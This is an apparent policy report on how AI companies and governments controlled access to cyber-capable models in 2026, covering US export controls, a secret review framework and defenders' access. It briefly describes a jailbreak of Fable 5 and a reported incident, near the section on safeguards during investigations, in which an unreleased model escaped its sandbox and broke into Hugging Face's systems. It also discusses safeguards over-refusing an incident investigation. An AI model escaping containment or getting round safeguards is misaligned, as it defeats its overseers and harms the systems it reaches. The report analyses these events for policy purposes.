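In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that both companies had settled on selective access, and that this let them influence which security firms succeed. Anthropic's published criteria have since made its choices easier to predict, but the company can still narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a violation.

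OpenAI loosened its safeguards by training GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer requests than the public GPT-5.5. Anthropic gives Fable and Mythos users the same model and mainly changes the classifiers around it, so it can add a level of access, or tighten one after a jailbreak, without retraining the main model.

OpenAI and Anthropic also set different limits on who can develop exploits. Under the terms OpenAI published in May, a verified defender at the middle level could get a demonstration exploit for a known flaw. Anthropic puts exploit development in Red Team Access, which individuals can't get, though Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real. An independent researcher who needs to write exploits may therefore do better with OpenAI.

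OpenAI has kept a separate cyber model in its newer generation. In Anthropic's comparison table for version 5.2, GPT-6 Cyber scores 61% on a test of cyberattack scenarios and Mythos 5.2 scores 76.3%. According to the table's notes, the two scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users in late October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its general index. Google restricted the whole model, including uses unrelated to security, whereas Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and restricts certain tasks. A company may also hold a model back because it is still testing it or lacks the computers to serve everyone, so Carbon's limited release does not by itself show that Google was worried about cyberattacks.

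## June to November 2026: governments decide who gets access

Until June 2026, the companies that built the strongest models chose who could use them. On 2 June the US government ordered its agencies to design a voluntary procedure for reviewing such models before release. On 12 June it told Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the end of the month, officials were helping decide which customers got new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

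### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a review of models' cyber abilities only, so the review would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but not in cybersecurity.

The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of those abilities and to choose a threshold. A model that passes the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The agencies can choose whether to share test results with developers and researchers.

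The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

Some news reports described this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and that the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. A developer and the government could agree to limit a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

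Under another clause, the order creates no mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Trump could hardly have required one, since the order cites no law that would allow it. A standard closing clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot appeal under it.

The order also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It is meant to prevent duplicate scans of the same code, confirm the flaws participants find, and decide which patches are most urgent. It is aimed at the kind of backlog Project Glasswing ran into. The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses it to check incoming reports and remove duplicates before opening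 a case, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government had promised too much, though the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Funding is one problem, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The same report warns that collecting threat data and sensitive details of models in federal systems gives attackers a new target.

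### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on both models.

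| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter and disables both models for everyone |
| 14 June | More than 80 security executives and experts ask the government to lift the controls |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sues the government |
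| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to demonstrate an exploit.

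Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models. He required a licence before any foreign person could have access, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for Americans too. As a result, the American defenders in Project Glasswing also lost access to Mythos 5.

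The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He also claimed that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws were minor and already known. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts and calls the facts murky.

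Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried could write the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. On this evidence, a foreign spy could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was removed, and no American export control could withdraw Kimi K2.7.

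The tests did not show whether somebody could have extended the method to reach abilities that only Fable 5 had. If so, that would have been a better reason to act quickly. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026). He said that such analysis was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing unit. But White House officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Outsiders therefore could not compare the government's evaluation with Anthropic's.

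Many people also suspected that the June order was revenge. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted in bad faith, but without a published test, he could not easily show that he would have treated another company the same way.

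### How Anthropic got its models back

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Under Lutnick's letter of 26 June, organisations on an attached list could use Mythos 5 again, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government evidently trusted a list of approved organisations more than a safety classifier. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

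Meanwhile, Anthropic trained its new classifier to block the Amazon method. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the models had to be off for more than two weeks.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick can bring the controls back if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change.

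Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. Before broadly releasing a model that substantially advances abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government testers both the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help them. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers with them before publication, take part in the clearinghouse and supply computing power for government tests.

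### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies

On 26 June, the day of the partial approval, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had planned an open launch. OpenAI explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked for the limit and knew which partners were taking part. OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the quickest route to a broad release, but it did not want this kind of process to become the norm, since that would keep the best tools from defenders and others.

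The request had some basis in the model's abilities. OpenAI reported that on ExploitBench, the test of exploits against Chrome's code, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while writing about a third as many tokens. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public. In OpenAI's tests, Sol did not by itself produce a complete working exploit for Firefox or for Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks.

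The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, after a 12-day delay that probably did defenders little harm. A longer delay might have harmed them, because Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the PHP flaws later that summer. OpenAI was paying for the audit and might have given Calif preview access, but Wiz belongs to a competitor and might have waited longer.

### Is using a model an export?

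The Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It has often sent such "is informed" letters to chip makers about customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letters take effect without public consultation. Kessler told Congress that, unlike licence applications, they don't need other departments' formal agreement. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

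*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the legal grounds. Lutnick relied partly on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in named countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a rule that also applied to Canadians.

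It is also unclear what the government was controlling. A model's files most easily count as technology, but customers never receive them, so a control on the files alone would have affected mainly Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the safeguards. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could also count as technology if they contain information needed to build equipment or software that is already controlled. Lutnick's letter covered all use of the two models and did not rely on this argument or name any such equipment.

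In the past, the department treated using software remotely as a service, not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's possible argument that access might amount to handing over the technology in pieces, because a foreign company could copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering a compiled program. An expert can recover source code this way, though slowly and imperfectly, yet the rules do not count giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. If the risk of reverse engineering does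 not make that an export, the risk of distillation probably does not make access to a model one either.

Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible on 15 June, before the letter became public. Mayer Brown and the *Harvard Law Review* essay were more doubtful once the letter's grounds were known, and their objections look strong as applied to ordinary customers. No court ruled on those objections. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped its suit after access returned. The Dutch dispute over the bird flu paper also ended without settling the law.

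### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August officials went through it with a few invited companies and told them that the government would not publish it. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported a worry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

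Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part. They encouraged companies to submit nearly final models instead of early versions, which makes the test more relevant but leaves less time to fix problems.

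Open models are exempt, which is convenient for academic researchers and small companies but means the government reviews only the releases that are easier to reverse.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the review "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies do not have to reveal the result of a review or even that one took place.

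Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the records on 1 September. It objected in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson's answer to such complaints: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them".

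On 30 October the government refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that this came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list:

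| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The government's reasons included national security, confidential legal advice and the secrecy of companies' customer lists. The last is understandable, since thieves could use a list of who has the best hacking tools. But it doesn't explain why the seven-page framework has to stay secret. The dates show that officials were still clearing customers ten weeks after GPT-5.6's approval, so the lists in June were not a one-off emergency measure.

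The administration also has an AI accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. The published milestones concern each company's internal controls and do not determine who may use a model.

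### Is it a licence in all but name?

Several organisations that rarely agree think the Trump administration has in effect created a licensing regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to such a regime, though no single step created it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June.

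They are formally wrong, because no law penalises a developer for refusing a review. But by Sacks's own account, the export controls came after Anthropic had turned down a request. Kessler also told Congress that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. A company that hears this will probably feel obliged to agree to the next request.

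Most critics accept that a government should sometimes be able to stop a release, so the disagreement is mostly about how officials should use that power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided that outside experts assess the model and the law protects companies from favouritism. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions.

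The first argument for government control is that an intelligence agency may know things it can't tell every AI company, such as which foreign groups are trying to get hold of a model or which flaws would do the most damage to a power grid. Publishing the test questions would also let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold. These are good reasons to classify the tests, but not the length of a review, the conditions for becoming a trusted partner or the procedure for a company that disagrees with the result.

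Public accountability is another reason. The public had no say when Anthropic chose about 50 organisations for Project Glasswing, but government officials answer to Congress and ultimately to voters. Congress can hold officials accountable only if it knows what they are doing. At Kessler's hearing, the senior Democrat on the committee, Gregory Meeks, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

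Common rules would also protect a careful developer from losing customers to a careless one. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government test for dangerous abilities as its foundation, and that this foundation is stronger than President Biden's 2023 order. So far, the government has treated developers unevenly. Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, and two weeks later OpenAI received a request, though their models had roughly comparable skills. But officials may have learned from the first case that a request was enough.

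Opponents worry about what a government could demand in return for approval. The James Madison Institute points out that if officials can block a company's revenue, they can extract concessions unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's campaign early access to a model and denying it to the other's. These abuses are hypothetical, and the promises Anthropic made in June all concerned security. But because the partner lists are secret, the public would have trouble finding out about such abuse.

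Large developers may gain from the arrangement because they help design the framework and can afford to keep staff in Washington, while small companies don't know the rules. According to Fortune (2026), much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were in August.

Kessler's defence was that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. A private letter is faster than a public rule, and a dangerous model could do harm while officials collect comments. A law could let the government restrict a model immediately but require officials to explain the decision soon afterwards. The Center for American Progress proposes mandatory disclosure, review by a court and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change, in which the department would use an existing temporary category of export rules to publish the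 technical features that make a model subject to export controls. Courts alone are too slow. Legion sued 11 days after the shutdown began, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

### China's draft list and Britain's testers

China proposed its own export controls on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, app or programming interface. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, was aimed at foreigners using a model that stayed on American servers. The Chinese draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for other open-source exports.

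The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Companies now have a draft to plan around, but the system is no looser. Exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The Chinese government can already veto which AI products its own citizens can use.

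Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but cannot license or ban them. It depends on developers for access, and has influence because they want to know what it finds. OpenAI patched the jailbreaks the institute found in ChatGPT agent, but Anthropic still made the decision to release Fable 5 after the institute tested it.

| | Applies to | Can it block access? | Are the rules public? |
|---|---|---|---|
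| US letter of 12 June | Anthropic | Yes, for all foreigners | Only because Bloomberg published the letter |
| US framework | Developers that volunteer | Not formally | No |
| China's draft controls | Exporters of 23 technologies | Yes, but not use over the internet | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that volunteer | No | It has no release rules, but publishes many test results |

A tester without the power to ban models may learn more, because companies have less to fear from showing it unfinished ones. But it can't do anything about a company that ignores a bad result. The United States could have let CAISI publish its findings while another body made the decisions, but it silenced CAISI and gave the main role to security agencies.

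American rules may also affect the British institute's access to models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

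## June to December 2026: infrastructure operators and defenders outside the programmes

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, which had started in April with around 50, mostly large American technology companies. The new members were based in more than 15 countries, and many came from power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the strongest cyber tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were about one in a thousand of them.

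### A test that favours suppliers

Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if someone attacked it successfully. For most of those it chose, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. No local utility serves nearly that many people. New York City's water system, the largest in the United States, supplies fewer than 10 million, but an attack on a company that sells pump controllers to thousands of water systems might affect 100 million. Many of the new members were suppliers of this kind.

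Anthropic did not publish a list. The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* repeats some names from the Financial Times, including the login company Okta, the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. Of those named, SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, is the closest to a utility.

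Choosing suppliers makes sense because one repair by a supplier can protect all its customers. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) cites the security firm Mandiant's finding that the four flaws attackers exploited most in 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as firewalls. The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon got into critical networks through flaws in Fortinet, Ivanti and Cisco equipment. Operators can't repair the code in these devices themselves, so they have to wait for the manufacturer to do it.

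But suppliers can't fix everything. In the five infrastructure attacks that IAPS reviewed in 2025, the main cause was badly chosen settings, which the operator usually has to correct. Counting the people affected leaves out how long they would be affected. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that a power grid with good fail-safes may recover in hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. They would prioritise services that people can't do without, as well as suppliers with many customers.

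### What a small operator needs first

Imagine a water company that supplies a small town and has one person looking after its computers. If Anthropic gave it Mythos tomorrow, the company would still need several other things before its water supply became any safer:

- An inventory of its systems. It can't scan a controller that nobody remembers installing, or tell whether a newly announced flaw affects it.
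- Someone to check the findings. This person has to know the plant well enough to judge whether an attacker could reach a flaw and what would happen if a repair went wrong.
- Suppliers who will write patches. The company probably doesn't have the source code of its control software, and the contract may forbid changes to it.
- Planned downtime. Somebody has to install the patch, test it and be ready to run the pumps by hand if it fails.

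*Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES), warns that gaps in much the same areas could now cause financial and operational problems faster than before. Vaibhav Garg, who leads cybersecurity research at the internet provider Comcast, made a similar point at a panel in Washington on 3 June, saying that many organisations can't run the models, validate the findings, decide what to fix first and patch at scale, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026). Small and rural telecom companies are among the most exposed.

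An invented example shows how the delays add up. Suppose a scan of the water company's systems reports 100 flaws, of which 90 are real. Each report takes two hours to check, and the one employee can spare five hours a week, so checking them all takes 40 weeks. Sixty of the real flaws are in suppliers' products. The company can fix the other 30 itself, but it shuts down for maintenance only once every three months and can safely make ten changes each time, so those repairs take three shutdowns, or about nine months.

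If the company hired a contractor and halved the checking time, the repairs would still need three shutdowns. A better model that found another 100 flaws would only lengthen the queue of repairs. A copy of the plant's systems for testing repairs would help more, since the company could then make more changes per shutdown. The company also has to install the suppliers' 60 repairs, although a single update may contain dozens of them.

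Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that patching every flaw in a hospital or utility is disruptive and often unnecessary. An operator should start with the flaws that attackers are likely to use. Where it can't patch, it should use other protections, such as disconnecting a controller from the internet. A model could help sort the flaws, but it would need accurate information about the plant from the company's inventory.

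Utilities struggle to hire security staff because they compete with banks and other richer employers. Even if they raised salaries, training enough people could take years, according to Ee and Kraprayoon. Regulated organisations also need time to learn when they can trust a new tool.

Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Anthropic's prices have since fallen by about two-thirds, but smaller models may have become cheaper too. For a utility whose main problem is poor settings, a cheap model that checks them daily would probably be more useful than one expensive search for unknown flaws.

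### Private gatekeepers and the 30-day window

Garg also objected to letting AI companies decide who gets protection. Garg wanted "a public and transparent and well-coordinated process", like the one the industry developed for disclosing software flaws, and warned that without it the companies might leave out organisations that critical infrastructure depends on. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that developers can't see classified threat intelligence and know less than the government about which systems federal agencies rely on.

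Anthropic partly agreed. On 30 June it called for a lasting, transparent process, set out in regulation, that would make defenders more certain of their access. Since October, infrastructure operators have been able to apply for Defense Access, the lowest level of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, as Help Net Security reports. This improves on access by invitation, but Anthropic still writes the criteria and judges the applications. Letting the government choose who gets access wouldn't necessarily be more open, since the administration has kept its own lists of trusted partners secret.

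Amy Robertson of MITRE, a contractor that does research for the US government, thought the 30 days in the new executive order might be enough to find some of the worst problems but not to respond to them. The limit applies to government testing, not to repairs, but Robertson was right that repairs take longer. Verizon reported a median of 43 days to repair flaws already under attack, and a small utility probably takes longer.

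The first Glasswing members had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public. Those that joined on 2 June, including the utilities that patch most slowly, had it for one week at most. Fable 5's safeguards still withheld the strongest cyber abilities, so the members' lead did not end with its release.

Jaya Baloo of Aisle told Help Net Security that limits on access widen the gap between strong and weak defenders. Large companies can hire more people to make up for a missing tool, while a small firm or public body may need the tool because it can't hire anyone. Baloo, whose company sells a competing product, also gave the best argument for limits, which is that they reduce the number of people who can carry out a sophisticated attack, even if they don't stop the most determined attackers.

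The complaint about small organisations' lack of access is strongest for tools that save staff time. A model that sorts alarms or drafts a tested repair could help the water company's one employee, while one that mainly finds more flaws would give that person extra work, so the company loses less by being denied it.

### Blocked during an investigation

Safeguards can cause more trouble during an attack, when defenders have to study malware and exploits quickly. David Bianco of Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls the delay that safeguards cause the "safety penalty". In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its guardrails removed. The model escaped from its sandbox and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

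Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, which refused the request. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response, though Bianco does not say by how long. Hugging Face could switch because its business is running open-weight models, but a hospital in the same position would probably have had to do the analysis by hand.

The best published measurements of blocking come from Anthropic. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a test of whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages, and ran each challenge five times. Help Net Security reports the results:

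| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 of 50, all at the first request | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

These rates come from challenges that resemble attacks, which Anthropic intends to block for everyone below Red Team Access, so they don't show how often an incident responder would be interrupted. A fair test would count interruptions during work that Defense Access is supposed to allow, such as analysing malware or reconstructing a break-in. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, and a collection of such records would be better evidence than one dramatic case.

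Anthropic replies that a wide release meant accepting false positives, and it has reduced them since. Defense Access is the company's main way of helping incident responders, but it helps only those who apply in time. Even a two-day review is too long once an intruder is in the network, so operators should get approved and test a backup model before an incident.

### Defenders outside the United States

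Foreign defenders had less access than American ones for much of the year, and it could change without warning:

| Period in 2026 | Model | Who could use it outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| April and May | Mythos Preview | Some members in Britain |
| From 2 June | Mythos Preview | Newly chosen organisations in more than a dozen countries |
| 12 to 26 June | Mythos 5 | Nobody, because Anthropic had disabled it everywhere |
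| 26 to 30 June | Mythos 5 | Only foreign employees of approved organisations |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Nobody at launch |
| From 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and later models | Applicants that pass Anthropic's checks |

When the US government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June, it approved access for organisations that operate and defend American critical infrastructure. There were more than 100 of them, according to a Semafor report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Anthropic and the government were still discussing access for the company's foreign partners when the export controls ended on 30 June.

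eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September only to certain US organisations. The Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) says the limit lasted until the new verification levels opened five weeks later. The government had withdrawn its export controls two months before the launch and kept its later framework secret, so no published rule explained why a foreign power company was excluded.

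Those five weeks probably hindered foreign defenders little in finding flaws in source code, because the public model Claude Opus 5 was about as good at this as Mythos 5.1. Defenders who needed to prove that a flaw was exploitable lost more. The uncertainty may have done more harm than the five weeks themselves, since an operator is unlikely to build its defences around a model that another country's government can switch off.

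In Europe, the June expansion covered organisations in France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden. The named recipients include SWIFT and Euroclear, which settles trades in shares and bonds. Both are based in Belgium and serve banks in many countries. Repairing their systems protects those banks' payments and trades, but a bank can't use SWIFT's access to search its own software for flaws, and a financial regulator can't use it to check a bank's security claims.

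### India's requests

India's experience is better documented. In April, payment companies including Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications pressed Anthropic for early access so that they could test their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). The first Glasswing group had no Indian members, and the software industry body Nasscom asked Anthropic to include some, according to Outlook Business' *Why India Is Seeking Access to Anthropic’s Mythos Despite Security Concerns*. Nasscom's reason, as reported by The Tech Portal, was a good one by Anthropic's own test: Indian companies maintain code that people use all over the world.

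Officials also wanted Anthropic to host its models in India, because they thought systems for banking, telecoms and other critical services shouldn't depend on computers under another country's control. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* adds that Indian banks have particular reason to want an early start, since they can't patch quickly when their systems have to stay available.

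The June expansion admitted fewer than ten Indian organisations, according to Free Press Journal. They were understood to include CERT-In, the national agency that responds to cyberattacks, and a body that protects infrastructure such as banking and power, according to The Indian Express. Days later, the US government's order made Anthropic disable its newest models. The Indian government began planning domestically controlled AI infrastructure to soften the effect of any future restriction, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

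On 13 July India's top information technology official, S. Krishnan, was still describing access to Mythos as under discussion with Anthropic and the US authorities. This is hard to reconcile with the June report. CERT-In may have been chosen but not yet given the model, or the export order may have interrupted the arrangement.

In the meantime, CERT-In tested software with other models. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) describes these models as offering 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities but gives no method for the figure. If it means that they find 60–70% of the flaws Mythos finds, India could start fixing most of them without Mythos, but an attacker with Mythos could still exploit the rest.

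CERT-In later got access to Mythos for controlled tests with limited data on an isolated system, as Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reports. In November, Data Ingenious, the Jaipur company that makes the email platform XgenPlus, announced that it had Mythos 5.2. Its chief executive wrote that the model's security was "now delivered to our customers", but the company's statement described a plan that still needed technical validation. If the plan works, customers will get safer email without using Mythos themselves.

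### Free credits and shared services

In early June Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, smaller governments can get up to $100,000 each, along with weekly training and help from Anthropic's engineers. Extra places may be available for large local bodies, including districts that run power, water, transport and ports. GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026) gives a limit of 100 members. Its headline is misleading, because the credits are for public models such as Claude Opus 4.8, not Mythos.

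Public models are a reasonable place to start. Anthropic says one state's security team used its products to find more than 40 flaws in a few hours, but doesn't say how many the team fixed. The credits are also small next to the $100 million Anthropic offered to Glasswing's members, which would be $500,000 each even if all 200 shared it equally. And towns can't use credits to pay employees to check findings. The weekly training may therefore be more valuable than the credits, especially since the federal government has cancelled funding that state and local security teams relied on.

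A shared service could do more for a town that has no security team. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* suggests grants, training and direct government services modelled on those of CISA, which already scans and monitors other organisations' systems. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt propose that CISA and the NSA trial AI systems that find weaknesses in federal networks by attacking them. If these work well, CISA could offer the same testing to local governments and infrastructure operators.

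One skilled team could then serve hundreds of operators, and the government would have to vet only that team. But thieves would want the team's list of weaknesses in hundreds of water and power systems. And unless the team also helped with repairs, each operator would get a longer list of problems with nobody to fix them.

### Repairs at the supplier and help on site

In August, Anthropic argued that the fastest way to help hospitals and utilities was to build Mythos into the security products they already use. Operators then don't have to learn a new tool or apply for access. This should work well where a supplier has many similar customers. Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that the market will do enough by itself, because small utilities are fragmented and have little money, and security companies have few reasons to build products for them.

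They want governments to pay for the missing work. Their example is UPGRADE, a programme of more than $40 million run by ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. It brings together equipment makers, security experts and hospital technology staff to build tools that find and patch flaws. One team is building a digital copy of a whole hospital's systems, so that engineers can test whether a patch would stop a scanner working before they install it on the real one. National laboratories could provide similar copies of water and power systems.

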